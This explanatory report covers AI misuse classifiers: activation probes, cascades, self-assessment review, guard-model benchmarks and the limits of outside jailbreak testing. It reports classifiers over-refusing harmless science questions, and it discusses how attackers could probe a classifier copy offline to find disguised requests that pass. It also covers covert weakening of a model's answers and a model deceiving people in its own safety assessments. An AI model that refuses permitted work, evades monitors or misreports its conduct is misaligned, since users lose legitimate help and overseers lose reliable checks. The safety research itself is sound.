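The team tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teamers whose work it had not used for training. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It beat the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost matched the second-stage one. Averaging and softmax weighting each helped, and the two together worked best. Using fewer layers made the results worse.

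However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so it would be a poor choice for making the final decision on a chemistry student's questions by itself. The test also used recorded attacks, which nobody had adjusted to beat this probe.

### Combining the probe with a text classifier

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

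z = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose a farmer asks how a pesticide breaks down in soil. The probe gives the exchange a logit of 2, or 88%, so the system escalates it. The text classifier gives it −3, or 5%. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, or about 44%. If the threshold is 50%, the answer continues. Had the text classifier given a logit of 1 instead, the combined score would have been 1.55, or about 82%, and the product would have stopped the answer. (The scores and the threshold are invented.)

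Averaging classifiers' scores helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. If two text classifiers both give a disguised request a low score, the average is also low and the attack gets through. If only one misses it, the other's high score may lift the average above the threshold. Similarly, a low score from one classifier can cancel a false alarm from the other.

On the red-teaming exchanges, the two text classifiers' scores correlated more strongly with each other than the probe's scores did with the Haiku-based classifier's. Combining the two text classifiers worked only modestly better than using the better one alone, while adding the probe to the Haiku-based classifier reduced successful attacks much further. The team chose the best weighting for each pair on the same exchanges they used to test it, so the results for all the combinations look slightly better than they should.

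This provides some of the evidence on shared failures that the debate about layered safeguards usually lacks. It doesn't show that the probe and the text classifier fail independently. They share at least one weakness, because both learned from the same training data, and that data doesn't cover dangers the constitution leaves out.

### Costs and refusals of the four systems

The costs in this table are relative to those of the older pair of classifiers.

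| System | Relative cost | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Using a probe as the first stage nearly eliminates the first term of the cost formula, so the total falls from 0.43 to about 0.055. This roughly eightfold reduction matches what the team reports. This last system also had the fewest serious vulnerabilities per attempt in red-teaming.

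The figure of about 1% extra computing is Anthropic's estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same text classifier adds a larger percentage to the computing a smaller model needs.

The team measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without acting on the results. Out of 10,000 queries, about 550 would go to the second stage and 5 would end in a refusal. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its original classifiers. But the version of the older design that the team built for this comparison refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop does not come from the new architecture. The production system also refuses slightly more than the cascade before it, so its clearest advantage is lower cost.

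A probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. The probe described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also implements one fixed policy and needs access to its target model's activations. These limitations make such a safeguard hard to sell separately. The researchers hope to develop probes that accept a written description of what to detect, so that a new policy would not require a new probe.

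### Google's and OpenAI's versions

Google has also put probes into Gemini, its family of language models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked only at inputs. The researchers chose cybersecurity partly because it is difficult, since harmful requests closely resemble those that people defending computer systems make every day.

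Long inputs were the main problem. A probe that averages its scores over a whole document can miss a harmful passage of 20 tokens among 10,000, because the other tokens' scores outweigh it. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long document is more likely to contain a high score by chance. The selected probe computes a weighted average of the scores in every 10-token window and takes the highest result. Training directly on long inputs would have cost more than ten times as much for similar accuracy.

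Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats an input as harmless if its probe score is below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model, which judges them using written instructions. With about 8% of inputs going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

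In Google's design, a high enough probe score decides the outcome by itself. Anthropic's system always runs the text classifier before blocking, which takes more compute but can correct the probe's false alarms. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless science so often when used alone that the extra check seems worthwhile for chemistry and biology.

The two companies also differ on how well probes resist attack. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's answer much more easily than its internal activations. At Google, Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the systems cover different subjects and Google's does not examine the model's answer. They do suggest that resistance to attack depends on the particular system, and that using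 activations does not guarantee it.

According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI described a two-tier biology monitor in 2025. The first tier is a fast classifier that decides whether the content concerns biology, and only biology content goes on to a second check that takes more compute. The first tier's task is easier than that of Anthropic's first stage because it doesn't have to judge intent or danger. But it escalates all biology content, including questions about photosynthesis, so the compute required depends on how much of the traffic concerns biology.

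OpenAI still checks higher-risk uses in two steps, pausing the streamed answer as described earlier. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports its tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received one version with the separate biology classifiers switched off and others with the full safeguards.

### Reviewing conversations after the answer

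A developer can save still more by not trying to block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude review each of its own conversations. After every answer, the system adds a short hidden instruction to write a safety assessment. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. It adds a one-sentence explanation.

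Self-assessment, like a probe, takes little extra computation because it reuses work the model has already done. When the model finishes its answer, its intermediate results for the whole conversation are still in memory (in the KV cache), so it only has to process the short instruction and write a few more tokens. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, in *Every chat record must secretly pass review!* (2026), this adds less than 2% to the computing needed on real traffic.

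Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a language model given written instructions. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those it had marked as high priority. These percentages measure agreement between two AI systems, so they don't reflect misuse that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, because it means about 1,000 mistaken flags in 100,000 harmless conversations, compared with about 50 refusals at the production classifier's rate. A 1% rate is much easier to tolerate in a review queue sorted by priority.

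ifeng reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Blocking also shows attackers which message triggered it, so they can reword the message and try again. Review after the fact gives them no such signal. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the safety team. In one case, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This review happens after the harm is done, so the live classifier is still needed to stop even a single dangerous answer about weapons.

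Self-assessment also seems to work better on types of harm left out of its training. When Anthropic removed either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training examples, the model still caught nearly as many cases of the missing type, including at least 80% of fraud cases. Sangfor's much more specialised classifier caught only 43% of gambling requests before it had trained on any. Self-assessment also depends heavily on model size. In a comparison of four models, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

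The model learned to write its assessments from examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have inherited that model's blind spots. Its assessments are also less reliable as a check on its own misconduct, because a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments.

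## Why are these classifiers usually built in and not sold separately?

Many safeguard classifiers are available separately. Anyone can download one and run it alongside a language model, or send text to a cloud company that classifies it. The exceptions are the classifiers that leading AI companies rely on to guard against weapons and serious hacking. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems that outsiders can use to screen conversations, but left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because other companies cannot attach them to their own products.

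### Guard models and filtering services

Classifiers that anyone can download are usually called guard models. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories the text violates. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories, one of which covers weapons of mass destruction. The list mentions hacking and malware only as examples of non-violent crime. Developers can rewrite the list, but the model may not follow the new wording reliably. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists every version of Llama Guard as not supporting user-defined categories.

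Google's ShieldGemma covers less. According to Google's *Model Page*, it comes in three sizes, works in English, and checks for sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A later model, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), checks only images.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input each time it runs. The operator of a gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and the model would work through the rule step by step and give a verdict with its reasoning. The operator could later change the rule without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the step-by-step reasoning is too slow and expensive for many platforms to run on all their content.

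Some classifiers are available as cloud services, which work without a download. Microsoft sells Azure AI Content Safety, the security company Lakera sells Lakera Guard, and OpenAI offers a free moderation service. Amazon and Google sell filters too, but Waibl and colleagues did not test them.

Their main test used 1,100 clearly harmful requests, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 clearly harmless ones. The weapons column in this table covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

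| System | How people get it | Harmful requests caught | Weapons | Hacking | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Download | 94.9% | 100% | 99% | 0.0% |
| Lakera Guard | Cloud | 89.6% | 98% | 92% | 20.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Download | 89.0% | 97% | 99% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | Cloud | 74.1% | 88% | 90% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Download | 70.4% | 77% | 86% | 2.0% |
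| Azure AI Content Safety | Cloud | 52.9% | 51% | 7% | 1.7% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Download | 18.3% | 58% | 0% | 0.0% |

Microsoft's figures come from a single run and the others from five. Its filter caught about 90% of hate speech, sexual content and self-harm requests but almost no hacking requests, so its low total mostly reflects which categories it covers. ShieldGemma-2B did poorly in almost every category. This may be partly because it had less training data. *TRACE* lists 10,500 training examples for ShieldGemma and 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

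The best guard models caught nearly every plain request about weapons or hacking, so the ability to recognise these subjects doesn't set the built-in classifiers apart.

### What the built-in classifiers add

The built-in classifiers have to catch disguised requests while rarely interrupting other users. Waibl and colleagues also tested disguised requests, but on five specialised jailbreak detectors and a range of general-purpose language models instead of general guard models such as Qwen3Guard. They asked the general-purpose models whether each prompt was harmful. Lakera Guard, one of the specialised detectors, caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of similarly disguised harmless requests. All five detectors flagged more than a quarter of these harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the general-purpose models, did better, catching 90.5% of the attacks and flagging 15.9%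 of the harmless requests.

By comparison, Anthropic's production system refuses about 0.05% of all queries. The figures aren't directly comparable, because few real users disguise harmless questions as jailbreaks. Anthropic might also want some of those disguised questions flagged, since it trains its input classifiers to flag private codes whatever the question. Still, a company that installed one of these detectors would have to expect many more false alarms on unusual but innocent messages.

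OpenAI has released part of its own approach as gpt-oss-safeguard. Its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, reads policies in the same way. As the second tier of OpenAI's biology monitor, Safety Reasoner checks the model's answers against a detailed classification of biological content. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for this kind of safety reasoning.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gave outsiders the method behind its internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, but not the specialist knowledge. OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data when it trained the public version, and users have to write the policy themselves. The public version is also somewhat less accurate than Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger public model did so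 for 46.3% of texts and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%.

### Why developers keep them inside

Developers have said much more about how they build these classifiers than about why they don't sell them separately. Outsiders have to infer many of the reasons from the design, and some are much stronger than others.

**Lower cost.** Anthropic states openly that it reuses the guarded model's computation to save money. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large model to recognise requests about biological weapons. This detected slightly more than a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computing, and by the team's illustrative figures it added only about 4%. (They withheld the real figures for commercial reasons.)

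A separately sold classifier can't save computation this way. The retrained layer works only on top of all the earlier layers, so handing it over would mean handing over most of the guarded model too.

**Dependence on one model.** A probe has a similar limitation, because its weights fit only one model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a production probe that uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a company with a different model could not use it. This may discourage Anthropic from selling its probes, but that is an inference from how they work.

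Neither reason applies to the second-stage classifier in Anthropic's system. It takes only text as input, so it could in principle check conversations with any company's model.

**Security.** The strongest reason for keeping the text classifier private is that an attacker with a copy could test disguised text on it without limit. Anthropic has stated a version of this concern. Sharma and colleagues left some details of the training method out of their description "to preserve system security". Applying that reason to the classifier itself is a small inference.

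An attacker with a copy of a classifier could test many attempts on it quickly. Anthropic's red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on its production system over an estimated 1,736 hours. In speed tests by Waibl and colleagues, one graphics processor running Qwen3Guard-8B processed large batches of short requests at about 10 milliseconds each. At that rate, checking 198,000 requests would take roughly 34 minutes and cost less than a dollar. The attacker wouldn't risk losing an account, and nobody else would have a record of the attempts.

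This exaggerates the advantage somewhat. Real attacks are often much longer, and a disguised request that gets past the copy must still produce a useful answer from the guarded model. But the attacker could do most of the searching privately and send only the most promising attempts to the real product.

Anyone who has a classifier's weights can calculate which texts it will miss, and replacing the classifier means training a new one. This makes it hard to apply a rule cryptographers have long argued for, that a system should stay safe even if everyone knows how it works. Cryptographers can follow the rule because the only secret in their systems is a short key, which they can replace.

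A classifier can stop an answer partway through only if it sits between the model and the user's screen. This presumably favors the company that runs the model, but other companies can put a classifier there too. A business that downloads a language model controls its output completely. One that buys answers from another company can hold back each passage until its own classifier has checked it, which adds a short delay.

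**Dangerous training material.** Anthropic's training method depends on a helpful-only model, but Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason for keeping the classifiers private. The need for such a model is also less of a barrier than it sounds, because Waibl and colleagues produced harmful requests and answers with an uncensored model that anyone can download. They didn't check the answers for factual accuracy because this was outside their expertise. A good weapons classifier probably needs more realistic examples, and few people are qualified to judge them.

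A seller could keep the examples private and release only the classifier, but this might not be entirely safe either. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier was trained partly to predict the next word of the example answers, including the harmful ones. A released copy might therefore be able to reproduce some of the material it is meant to block.

Anthropic tunes its classifiers' thresholds to general conversations, so the classifiers would interrupt users of a chemical supplier's chatbot more often. Anthropic has not given this as a reason not to sell them separately, and it is a weak one because a buyer can adjust the threshold. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a middle label called "controversial". In tests by Waibl and colleagues, it caught 94.9% of harmful requests when they counted that label as harmful and 82.3% when they didn't.

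### The case for separate release

The main arguments for release are that other companies could use the classifiers, outsiders could improve them, and testers could measure them directly. OpenAI's release announcement for gpt-oss-safeguard quoted Vinay Rao, technology chief of ROOST, which supports open-source tools for online safety. Rao argued that organisations "deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies".

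Selling classifiers separately would benefit other companies. A small business that runs a downloaded language model has to find its own safeguards, and it is unlikely to employ experts on nerve agents. A ready-made classifier would protect its product from misuse by customers, but it would not stop someone from downloading the same model and misusing it at home without a classifier.

The downloadable classifier *HaloGuard 1.0* shows that outsiders can already follow Anthropic's published method without access to its classifiers. They mainly lack the company's specialist knowledge and its experience of attacks.

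Outsiders have also improved guard models whose weights are public. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors, including guard models and probes. All seven were better at catching requests that a language model would refuse anyway than requests it would answer. Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on examples chosen to correct this, and it caught far more of the requests that the model would answer. Nobody outside Anthropic could retrain Anthropic's classifiers this way.

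Attackers can also read research on a classifier's weaknesses. A company can replace a built-in classifier for all its users at once, but it can't recall downloaded copies, so attackers can keep using a published weakness against anyone who hasn't updated.

A developer could avoid releasing the weights by running the classifier as a paid service. Customers would send text and receive a verdict, and the developer could limit the number of requests and log them. This would address much of the security objection, but an honest customer testing the service would send thousands of dangerous requests, just as an attacker would. The developer would have to vet its customers, or reveal less by returning only a yes or no instead of a score.

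### What a tester can measure

A tester who has a separate classifier can measure both of its error rates directly. Suppose the tester sends it 1,000 requests that experts have labelled harmful and 10,000 that they have labelled harmless, and it flags 930 of the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones. It has missed 7% of the harmful requests, and its false positive rate is 0.2%. The tester can read the 70 missed requests to see what they have in common, then change the threshold and run the test again.

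The test set is too small to measure these rates precisely. In the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, it would interrupt 1,300 of every 100,000 harmless conversations, compared with about 50 at the rate Anthropic reports. By the same statistical method, a tester would need about 7,700 harmless requests, with none flagged, to show that the rate is below 0.05%.

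A cloud service can also change between tests. Lakera Guard's false positive rate rose from 16.0% to 20.3% in about six months, most likely because Lakera updated the product. A downloaded model stays the same, so other testers can check a result years later.

None of these scores applies to a built-in classifier, even one that shares a base model with a system in the benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught only 64.6% of the harmful requests when Waibl and colleagues asked it in one short instruction whether each was harmful. Anthropic builds its production text classifier from the same model, but first trains that model on a large set of labelled examples about particular weapons. The benchmark's 11 categories also include hate speech and sexual content, which the weapons classifier isn't meant to catch. The scores are therefore no evidence that Anthropic's classifier is weak or that Qwen3Guard,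 which scored high on plain requests, could replace it.

Even a perfectly measured detection rate doesn't measure how much protection a classifier adds to a particular model. This table uses invented counts for 1,000 harmful requests and two classifiers, A and B.

| | Requests | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model would refuse | 900 | 880 | 805 |
| The model would answer | 100 | 50 | 95 |
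| Total | 1,000 | 930 | 900 |

Classifier A has a higher detection rate than B, 93% to 90%, but it lets through 50 requests that the model will answer, while B lets through only 5. Karne's results suggest that real monitors tend to resemble A.

With a built-in classifier, the tester has the opposite problem. Suppose the tester sends the same 1,000 requests to a product that uses classifier A and gets 50 harmful answers, the number that matters most to the public. Suppose the tester also knows that the model alone would refuse 900 of the requests. The classifier must have caught 50 of the other 100, but it could have caught any number of the 900. Unless the product shows which safeguard blocked each request, the classifier's detection rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

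The difference between a 95% and a 5% detection rate becomes important once someone finds a way around the model's refusals. If the classifier's verdicts stay the same, 50 of 1,000 harmful requests would get harmful answers at the higher rate, compared with 950 at the lower rate.

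## What can an outside tester not see?

An outside tester usually sees only what a customer sees, which is an answer, a refusal or a notice. Working out which part of the product caused that result is called the attribution problem. A harmful request can fail because the input check blocked it, the guarded model refused, the output check stopped the answer, or the product passed the request to a weaker fallback model. If an answer is too vague to be useful, the model may not know the subject, or a safeguard may have made the answer worse.

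### Two systems with the same result

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to each of two products, and 95 fail in each. This table uses invented counts to show what might have happened inside the products.

| What happened | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Input check blocked the request | 60 | 10 |
| Model refused | 20 | 10 |
| Output check stopped a harmful answer | 10 | 70 |
| Answer was too weak to help | 5 | 5 |
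| User got a harmful answer | 5 | 5 |

Now suppose attackers disguise their requests so that neither the input check nor the model's own refusals catch them. The model then answers all 100, and only the output check is left. In System X, the model originally wrote 20 answers, and 5 harmful ones reached the user. If that share stays the same, 25 harmful answers now reach the user. In System Y, the share was 5 out of 80, so about 6 do.

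A different attack might disguise the answers so that the output check misses them. System X would then give 15 harmful answers and System Y would give 75. A tester who knows only that 95 requests failed can't predict either result or tell the developers which check to improve.

### What a block notice reveals

Some products give testers more information. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's apps tell users when a flagged request goes to a less capable Opus model instead. Programs that send requests through the API get a refusal with a category by default. In Anthropic's example, the category is "cyber" and the model has written no output tokens, so the request was blocked before any answer began.

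A block's category identifies its subject but not whether the input or the output triggered it. Anthropic's instructions also differ on how to recognise a refusal by the model itself. *Handle streaming refusals* lists these refusals as ordinary text, which would make them easy to separate from classifier blocks. In the *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, however, both kinds return the same refusal code, and the category, when there is one, identifies which classifier fired. Without a category, it is therefore hard to determine whether a refusal code came from the model or a classifier.

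Testers can also use the timing of a refusal to infer what caused it. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1, the September 2026 version, on biology tasks. On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggested to LatchBio that the input classifier was responsible. On LatchBio's other benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after about 1,900 output tokens and four commands.

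The timing of a refusal narrows down the possible causes but doesn't identify the actual one. LatchBio says the later refusals happened because the model looked at the raw data before stopping. An output check could produce the same pattern, and so could an input check that flagged the data once the model had opened the file, since the classifiers on Fable models check files too.

Refusal rates also depend on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools, so two careful testers could get very different rates from the same model and tasks. On one LatchBio benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi, but only 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. With Opus 5, Claude Code had the higher refusal rate on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity.

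### What else is missing

An outside tester can't see the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 blocks 20 disguised requests. If they all scored about 0.95, an attacker would probably have to change them a lot to get one through. If they scored about 0.52, a slight rewording might be enough. The tester sees 20 blocks in both cases, so a run of blocks is poor evidence that the classifier would also block slightly reworded requests. Without scores, the tester also can't work out how a different threshold would change the rates of false positives and false negatives.

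An outside tester cannot see **the policy text** that defines what a classifier should block, and needs that definition before calling any result a mistake. Anthropic provides some of this information in its July 2026 list of cybersecurity uses that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block, though it warns that the classifiers may change.

Even with the list, an outsider can count blocks and missed requests but can't always tell which of them are errors. If the classifier blocks a scan of publicly accessible systems, the tester can't tell whether it misclassified the request or applied the safety margin as intended. According to the list, the classifiers also block searches for software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. To apply that rule, a tester would have to know what all those models can find.

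**A version without safeguards.** Without access to this version, a tester can't say how much dangerous ability the safeguards are holding back. Suppose ten attacks disguise dangerous questions and get past every check, but all ten answers are useless. If the same model without safeguards answers the undisguised questions well, the disguise may have confused it, or a safeguard may have weakened its answers. If it answers them badly too, the model probably lacks the knowledge, and the safeguards probably made little difference. This matters when the developer releases a more capable model, which may have the missing knowledge while the safeguards stay the same.

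Anthropic can make this kind of comparison because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and only vetted users can access Mythos. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark. The gap probably understates what the safeguards block, because Opus models completed the tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Mythos also keeps some safeguards, so it isn't a completely unguarded baseline.

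Outside testers can measure false positives only on the requests they send, not across a product's real traffic. *Fable5 classifier FPR*, a small independent test, found that Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, saw fallbacks in about 8% of its test tasks, most of them science questions. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. All three figures can be right, because they cover different requests and count different things.

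The share of requests a classifier flags depends heavily on the mix of requests it receives. Suppose it flags 36% of academic questions and 0.1% of everything else. If academic questions make up 2% of a product's traffic, the classifier flags about 0.8% of all requests. If they make up 10%, it flags about 3.7%. Only the developer knows the real mix, so outsiders can't measure how often the classifier interrupts ordinary users. They also can't check the 85% fall in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August, a figure from the company's own testing across its products.

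A developer can retrain a classifier or move its threshold without changing the model's name, so outside testers may get no notice of the change. The day after Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

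Anthropic announces major changes, but outsiders can't tell whether it makes smaller ones between announcements. In June, after a reported bypass had led to the model's withdrawal, Anthropic introduced a new classifier and warned that the classifier would flag more harmless coding requests, without saying how many more. With Fable 5.1 in September, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. If an attack works in July and fails in August, outsiders can't tell whether the second tester did something differently or the classifier changed. Resending a fixed set of harmless questions every week would reveal a broad change, but probably not one that affects only a particular attack.

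### The dispute over Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with one safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. It targeted work on frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. In that version, Fable 5 would still handle flagged requests, but Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness in ways that "will not be visible to the user".

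According to the system card, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activations with steering vectors, or change its behaviour with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But someone testing how well the model does AI research might send mostly the kind of requests that are affected.

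The launch announcement did not mention this safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post by an AI safety researcher, points out that the announcement listed only the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). The announcement also promised that users would know whenever one of those triggered a fallback.

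Some critics worried that the restriction, and especially the secrecy around it, would prevent academic researchers from benchmarking the model, according to Understanding AI. A low score on a test of AI engineering could mean either that Fable 5 was bad at the work or that Anthropic had weakened it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* is much less critical of the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, calling them frustrating but "intellectually consistent".

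Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10. In a statement to Wired, which Willison quotes in a second post, the company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic also said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that with the safeguard visible, users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

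One comment under the forum post suggests how hard the hidden version would have been to detect. After the change, a user checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper was switched to Opus 4.8, which did the work well enough that the user wouldn't have known without the notice. This is one anecdote, and switching models is a different mechanism from the original weakening, but an evaluator looking only at answer quality could easily have missed the switch too.

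### Did visible notices solve the problem?

With the notices, evaluators can now count the requests that a visible safeguard affected, but they still don't know how Fable would have answered them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that testers in June had to search Claude Code's logs to find out which model had done the work, because each switch to Opus was recorded in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

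Testers then had to decide how to score the blocked tasks. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second-highest on the list. When every refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the first includes Opus's answers and the second counts refused questions as wrong even if Fable 5 could have answered them.

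Leaving out the blocked tasks doesn't fully solve this either. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those where the safeguards brought in Opus. Opus may be weaker, but the blocked tasks may also have been harder. LatchBio also had trouble comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 in September, because the remaining samples were small and the tasks each model attempted differed in difficulty. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks.

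Other evaluators include the fallback in their results. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, Opus models wrote about 4% of the output tokens behind its overall score. This is a reasonable way to measure the product a customer gets, but it doesn't separate the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards. Visible notices also can't prove that no hidden safeguards remain, so outsiders have to rely on what the developer discloses.

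### Does secrecy protect a safeguard?

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. Safeguard classifiers can't follow it completely. But Anthropic said it hid its safeguard partly because building one that could withstand probing would have taken longer, which suggests that the hidden safeguard relied on secrecy more than it had to.

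Secrecy can still slow attackers down, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives the best argument for this. Many automated attacks depend on feedback about which attempts the safeguard flagged, and attackers learn much less from a slightly worse answer than from a notice. But the post also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't hide its biology and cybersecurity safeguards too, if hiding them works so well.

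Commenters disagreed about how long the protection would last. One thought China could learn to recognise the weakened answers in a few hours. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's full ability would have nothing to compare them with. The reply is convincing for a single answer, but a rival AI company could run the code that Fable wrote and compare its performance with that of other models' code. An academic evaluator with a small budget could do much less of this. Hidden weakening might therefore mislead honest testers for longer than it misleads the best-resourced competitors.

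Hiding a safeguard also makes it harder to improve, because users can't report false positives they don't know about. The forum post's author credits such reports with making Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. The author also worries that a developer could gradually widen a hidden safeguard, because users couldn't tell this from an ordinary decline in the model's performance.

Developers have the strongest reasons to withhold classifier scores and access to a model without safeguards. Scores would show attackers how close each attempt came to getting through, and a model without safeguards would give them the material they wanted. The reasons for withholding the policy text are weaker. Knowing the exact boundaries could help someone word a request to fall just outside them, but Anthropic judged that it could publish a detailed list for cybersecurity.

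Disclosing false-positive rates and the dates of classifier changes would help attackers very little. Attackers notice a change when an old trick stops working, but someone reading a three-month-old test report may never learn that the classifier has changed since the test.

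## How is a jailbreak test designed and scored?

In a jailbreak test, testers send disguised harmful requests to a guarded model and count how many get a harmful answer. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The rate depends on the questions, the attacks, the grading and the number of successes required, so two careful tests of the same product can give very different results.

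### The claim under test

A tester first has to decide what claim the result should establish. The claim has to be specific, such as "No attack in this collection gets detailed answers to most of these biology questions", because "This model is hard to jailbreak" is too vague to test. The specific claim doesn't cover attacks outside the collection.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an attack success rate to a survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors use the trial to estimate how future patients will do, and a tester uses the success rate to estimate how often a certain kind of attacker would succeed. The tester therefore has to specify what counts as a harmful answer, which harmful goals the attackers have, and what knowledge and resources they have. If two tests specify these differently, comparing their success rates is like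 comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, presents its test as a minimum standard in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). A model that fails lacks safeguards that other companies already use, but a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a broader argument, known as a safety case. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example for misuse safeguards.

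### Choosing the target questions

Anthropic's human red-teamers had to get answers to ten questions about weapons in the first programme and eight in the later ones. FAR.AI uses 72 harmful goals in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

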